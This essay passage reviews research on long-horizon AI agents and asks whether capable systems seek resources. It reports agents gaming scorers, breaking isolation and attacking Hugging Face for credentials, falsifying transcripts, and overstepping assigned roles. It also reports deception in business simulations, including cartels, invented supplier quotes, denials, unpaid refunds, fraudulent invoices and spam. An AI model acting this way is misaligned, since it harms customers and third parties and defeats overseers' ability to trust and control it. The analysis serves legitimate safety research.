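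Naam also argues, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon between June and October, that progress on real work is much slower than forecasts from METR's chart predict. However, OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both can be true if agents' ability to complete long tasks some of the time has improved faster than their reliability on short ones.

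### What fails as tasks get longer

An agent can fail at a long task by planning badly or by carrying out a good plan badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) isolated the second problem by giving language models the plan and all the facts they needed, so that they only had to carry out many simple steps in a row. Larger models kept going for longer, even when smaller ones made almost no mistakes on a single step. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

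An agent whose accuracy falls as it works can reliably complete only much shorter tasks. If the chance of a mistake stays at 0.1% per step, the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps without one. If the chance starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, that number drops to about 108.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which agents have to make their own plans. They define a task's length as the fewest actions an optimal policy would need to complete it. For example, finding and buying headphones for under $200 on a shopping site has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. They gradually lengthened tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 at tasks involving websites, operating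 systems, databases and simulated robots.

The task length at which agents failed depended heavily on the setting. A simulated robot could reliably move one block but fail completely when a task needed three moves in sequence, a length that agents on websites could handle. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors came to account for most failures. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. An agent may also forget a restriction it received at the start and then make a plan that violates it.

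A language model labelled the causes of failure, and the researchers checked its labels against human judgements on 40 attempts. Agreement was 0.84 between the model's labels and the human ones, compared with 0.61 between the humans themselves (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The categories overlap, since a single failed attempt can involve both forgetting and bad planning. The study is therefore good evidence that the mix of failures changes with length, but weaker evidence about the exact share of each.

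The two studies are compatible. Sinha and colleagues removed the need to plan, so the models they tested could fail only at execution. Wang and colleagues found that planning is among the first abilities to fail as tasks get longer, so models that can complete longer tasks don't necessarily plan better. Both studies tested models from 2025, and later models can handle considerably longer tasks.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models won't be enough and that developers must also improve agents' planning and memory methods. Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey of 1,547 papers. They distinguish the number of decisions a task requires, the amount of text a model can consider at once, and whether a system keeps information between sessions. An agent can complete a very long task with a model that considers only a little text at once if the software around the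 model, known as a harness, stores summaries and retrieves them when needed. In the studies they review, the harness often limits task length more than the model does.

### A ten-day campaign

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that worked for ten days while a person checked on it once a day. Its task was to reproduce a published finding in reinforcement learning that training collapses if a model learns from attempts by a version of itself that is too old, and that a correction to the method prevents this. The system ran about 40 experiments, used 2,215 of its 3,000 available GPU hours, and obtained the same result for models of two sizes.

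The ten days of work were divided into many much shorter model sessions. A clock started the main agent 211 times. On each run, the agent read a set of files, decided what to do next, wrote down the new state of the project and stopped. It lost its working memory 47 times and each time carried on from the files. It gave most of the work to other sessions, 403 with a routine model and 35 with a stronger one, and never read more than 40 lines of their raw output at a time. Before each experiment, the agent had to record what would count as success and when to abandon the attempt. A separate session with no memory of the project then looked for flaws in the plan, and in one case found a way to pass the test without solving the task.

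The files also changed the system's later behavior. A session that was supposed to watch a running job stopped too early and left a machine idle. The agent added a rule against this to its instructions for every later session. When another session did the same, the harness began blocking such sessions from ending, and the problem didn't recur.

Nijkamp and colleagues credit the harness with this persistence, and they are right in the sense that nothing else survived from one session to the next. But the models still had to interpret the results and choose the next experiment. Nijkamp and colleagues didn't run the project with a weaker model or a simpler harness, so they can't say how much the model and the harness each contributed. The system also referred 25 questions to the person in charge and reserved nine decisions for them. Nijkamp and colleagues call the project an existence proof,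 not a benchmark.

It does show that a system can pursue a goal for ten days even if its models can't keep all ten days of work in context. Like the forgetful inventors that a reader of Byrnes's essay imagined, the system relied on its notes. If such a system tended to acquire resources, the tendency might come as much from the instructions in its files as from any goals its models had learned.

### Length, depth of planning and quality

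METR's horizon and OpenAI's success rates measure how long a task agents can complete, not how far ahead they plan. In METR's example of a typical long task, debugging a complex system, each repair reveals the next problem, so an agent can't plan the later repairs in advance. To measure how far ahead agents plan, researchers would need tasks in which an early choice looks good for a known number of steps and then turns out badly. They could then vary that number to find the point at which an agent stops choosing correctly.

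An agent can also complete a task with a result far below the best possible. If passing the 100-step task required only 90 units, an agent that ignored the tool would pass every time but fall 44% short of the best score.

Measuring that shortfall requires a known optimum, and researchers can usually compute one only for small problems. Jones could compute it for Hex on boards up to 9×9. PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2022, includes tasks such as restacking blocks, for which a conventional planning program can find an optimal plan. But the best-known results on it concern models now several generations old. Wang and colleagues know the minimum number of actions each of their tasks requires, so they could in principle measure how many unnecessary actions agents take, though their study is about whether agents succeed or fail.

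Tests of the newest models mostly compare them with people. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The human players may have taken many more actions than necessary, so this result doesn't show how close Astra came to the shortest solution. Astra's overall score fell from 99.9% to 62.7% when the testers replaced OpenAI's supporting software with a neutral version.

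The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another way to measure the quality of AI systems' work. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models a recent record and up to $10,000 each to improve on it. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimates, very uncertainly, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 would buy about 4%. Nobody knows the shortest possible time, but by that estimate people were still finding improvements more cheaply than the agents at that budget.

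METR's original tasks are also limited as evidence about whether AI systems acquire resources. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Witkin highlights several differences from real work that METR's researchers had themselves listed. Few of the tasks punish mistakes, none involves other agents, and few require an agent to use a limited resource well. An agent can therefore do very well on them without having to choose between doing the work right away and first acquiring something that would make it easier.

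## Do capable systems find and use acquisition strategies?

Running a business does force an agent to make that choice. An agent with $500 can fill a vending machine with whatever the nearest wholesaler sells, or go a few days without income while it looks for a cheaper supplier. Several groups have put language models in charge of simulated and real businesses. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test, which gave investigators a more serious case to study.

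### What would count as evidence

An agent's behaviour supports the prediction about resources if it gains money, access or influence beyond what its operators gave it, and does so because this will help it later. If capability pushes systems towards this behaviour, the behaviour should also become more common or successful as models improve, or as developers train them on longer tasks.

If an agent is told to earn money, a rising bank balance shows only that it can do its job. Accepting a loss now for an advantage later, as a shop does when it undercuts a rival to drive it out of business, is stronger evidence that the agent is using an acquisition strategy.

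An agent can also gain access without planning far ahead. Suppose one agent comes across a password while fixing a program and uses it to finish sooner. Another spends three days collecting passwords for work it expects next month. Both end up with passwords, but only the second has made a long-range plan. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know when each agent started looking and whether it would stop if someone cancelled next month's work.

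### Power in small grid worlds

The most controlled experiments use worlds so small that a computer can calculate the best policy. One group of researchers placed agents in grids and mazes and measured the power an agent has at each square by how well it could do from there, averaged over random reward functions, much as Turner and colleagues do. In a three-by-three grid, an agent has more power in the centre than in a corner, because the best square is never more than two steps from the centre but may be four steps from a corner.

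The discount factor, γ, affected which squares were valuable. At γ = 0.01, an agent in a maze had about the same power at every junction, because little beyond the next step mattered. At γ = 0.99, only a few squares near the middle gave it the most power, because it could reach the whole maze quickly from there. The researchers then studied pairs of agents, one representing a human and the other a more powerful AI. Even when the agents' final goals didn't conflict, what was useful to one tended to be bad for the other.

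The researchers call this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, but their agents followed optimal policies that a computer had calculated. The experiments show what such agents would value in these worlds, but not whether a trained system would learn to value the same things.

### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 to run a simulated vending machine, which had a daily fee of $2. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the earnings. They ran each model five times and compared the results with those of one person who worked at the task for five hours.

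Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the person. But its worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it tried to restock the machine before its orders had arrived and eventually declared the business closed. When it kept being charged the daily fee, it tried to contact the FBI.

Even in its best run, Sonnet accumulated stock without much purpose. When the machine ran low, Sonnet ordered new products instead of using those already in storage. Net worth included unsold stock at its wholesale price, so the growing stockpile didn't hurt its score. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with.

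Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores models only on their bank balance after a simulated year. It also makes the business harder to run, with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The record balance has risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The table compares models' results with that figure. Gemini 3 Pro's result comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

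| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

The $63,000 estimate is calculated by assuming that a good player gets suppliers to halve their prices, works out the best mix of products from the first 60 days of sales, and then makes about $206 a day. Some of these assumptions are deliberately cautious, so the best possible score may be higher. Astra tops the leaderboard, but if the estimate is right, its score is at least 75% below the best possible, so it isn't near-optimal in the strict sense. If the record keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though one good idea about pricing could close much of the gap at once.

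Andon Labs says the best models stay active all year and get goods cheaply by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Searching for a supplier is a modest acquisition strategy, because the agent spends time now to make more from later sales. The higher scores are therefore some evidence that better models use such strategies more effectively, but better record-keeping and fewer breakdowns would also raise scores.

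*AutoVend* (2026) compares language-model agents with a rule-based method of controlling inventory instead of a human strategy. The agents manage a network of vending machines, and every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than the rule-based method.

### Cartels and invented quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied this several simulated months later. Raising a rival's costs earns nothing immediately, so it is better evidence of looking ahead than a high balance is. Schaffer's argument about firms with market power predicts such behaviour when there are few competitors.

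A round on 24 July 2026 gave a more mixed picture, because the model that broke the most agreements with its rivals came second. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also went into wholesaling, which wasn't part of its assigned job, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that it invented supplier bids. The $11,182 cited in some news reports that present Opus 5 as the winner is its score from the solo test.

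In an earlier competition, Opus 4.7 invented quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, refunded every customer and still made more money, although it took part in price cartels. A model can evidently beat a deceptive rival without deception, though deception may sometimes increase profits in this simulation.

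Such conduct hasn't grown steadily with each new model either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, deceived others and sought power in order to win. The company found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, which still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. Opus 4.8 also did worse on the business tests. Its restraint in business probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists with its robotics tests.

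Anthropic's next model reversed the trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Email volume doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because the share of emails that involved coordination was more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

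### Businesses with real customers

Models have been much less successful at making money from real people. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees persuaded Claudius to sell tungsten cubes well below cost, and Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run such a business.

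For a second phase, Anthropic (2025) moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and had it check prices and delivery times before it answered requests. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic made many changes, so the results don't show how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic considers the enforced procedures among the most effective changes. Following a checklist is closer to using a heuristic than to planning.

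Claudius kept missing easy gains. Its AI manager, Seymour Cash, demanded strict financial discipline but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee reported thefts from the shop, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below the minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone, so it was trying to gain something beyond its permissions. But Claudius was reacting to a new problem, and it backed down when someone objected. Anthropic suspects training the models to be helpful made them act more like friends than traders.

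Andon Labs later put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage. By September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Luna controlled more resources than most agents do, but people had given it the money and the premises.

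Some agents tried unscrupulous ways of making money and still earned none. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which each of seven models received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, which the researchers immediately voided. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Three days is a short time to find customers, but almost every agent chose to sleep for most of it, including one that slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

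In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from three developers came up with their own business ideas and competed to make the most profit. All 15 businesses listed on the benchmark's page had lost money.

| Developer of the models | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
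| Google | 5 | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

OpenAI's models lost the least money but made no sales, so they may have done best only by spending less. A business often loses money before it makes any, so later results could differ. But the results so far provide no evidence that models can reliably turn a small amount of real money into more.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test whether its agents could exploit known software flaws. During the test, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its findings in August, alongside independent research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The fullest account of the agents' reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),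 carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack. That is almost 60% of the agents that communicated, but at most about 3.5% of all the agents launched, assuming there were at least 20,000.

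These agents shared information and gave each other work, so they didn't make 700 independent decisions. One agent's rare discovery could spread to hundreds of others within the same test.

The first agents to look for a way to cheat usually had tasks that the benchmark's developers had unintentionally made impossible to complete honestly. Within hours, agents had found a general way to produce the required answers. But they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they got them, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that some agents had other reasons, including obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials.

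Obtaining credentials for later use is an acquisition strategy. The attack also served the agents' immediate aim of getting a passing score, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

There is good evidence that the agents planned. One compared several ways to fool the scorer and coordinated hundreds of other agents, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this, unless it expected to fail anyway, as some of these agents did.

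But METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented the scoring check the agents feared, so they could have passed without the attack, using the answers they found on the first evening. A better model of the world would have made them less likely to seek access here, which complicates the idea that agents acquire more as they approach optimal behaviour.

The investigators also looked for attempts to hide cheating. Agents had falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts in the dataset, but every case the investigators saw was a small test that was easy to notice. Greenblatt says agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

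An internal OpenAI model, which the company calls highly persistent, was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That share doesn't show that Sol was less inclined to join, because it also depends on how many agents used each model and how many of those agents had impossible tasks.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, though METR says any removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation covered little more than a week. According to an OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites, agents had been using similar unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the investigators didn't study that period.

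### Rival explanations

The prompt can't be the whole explanation for the ruthless behaviour in the vending-machine results. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 are told that only their final bank balance matters, so an agent that ignores refund requests may just be following instructions, but GPT-5.5 paid its refunds in the same competition. Following instructions also doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible recognised that their instructions didn't cover it.

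An agent may also behave badly because it thinks nobody real will suffer. AI Engineer (2026) summarises a talk in which Andon Labs showed Fable 5 concluding that it was reasonable to skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Claudius treated real customers much better than Opus 4.7 treated simulated ones, but Claudius ran on older models with different instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the simulation.

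Imitation could also explain some of the behaviour, since human writing describes many price-fixers and ruthless tycoons. Seymour Cash ended one message to Claudius with "Build the empire", although the business was just a small fridge. It was not ruthless when customers wanted refunds, which suggests that it had picked up the language of a tycoon without the strategy. Imitation explains less of the Hugging Face attack. The agents may have learned from human writing how hackers work in teams, but they also ran experiments on an unfamiliar scorer and used the results to decide what to try next.

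The impossible tasks help explain why agents began to cheat, but not why they went on to attack another company, since an agent can also report that it can't complete its task.

If training rewarded passing results that came from unnoticed cheating, it may have taught the agents to care about scores above all else. This closely fits the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, but nobody has established that it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Andon Labs also suggests that training rewards may explain Fable 5's conduct.

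None of this rules out planning. Training might lead an agent to pursue a passing score, and an impossible task might leave no honest way to get one, but the agent could still compare several dishonest ways and choose the most promising. Researchers would have to vary one factor at a time to find out what each contributes.

| Change | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Ask for a reasonable profit and fair treatment of customers | If misconduct disappears, the original prompt was a major cause |
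| Replace impossible tasks with difficult but solvable ones | If agents stop seeking outside access, the faulty tasks prompted the behaviour |
| Tell agents truthfully that outside access can't improve their score | An agent that compares consequences should lose interest, while one following a habit may continue |
| Train copies of one model with and without penalties for cheating | A difference between the copies would show that reward shaped the behaviour |

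Comparisons between commercial models can't replace these experiments, because two models usually differ in size, data and training methods. These comparisons also don't show whether a longer training horizon makes acquisition more common. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model on tasks of different lengths, then offering each copy a resource that helps only after a known number of steps. They should also give short tasks to the copies trained on long ones. If a copy still acquired the resource when the task was too short for it to help, the copy would probably be following a habit, like the earlier agent that built the tool even in a 15-step task.
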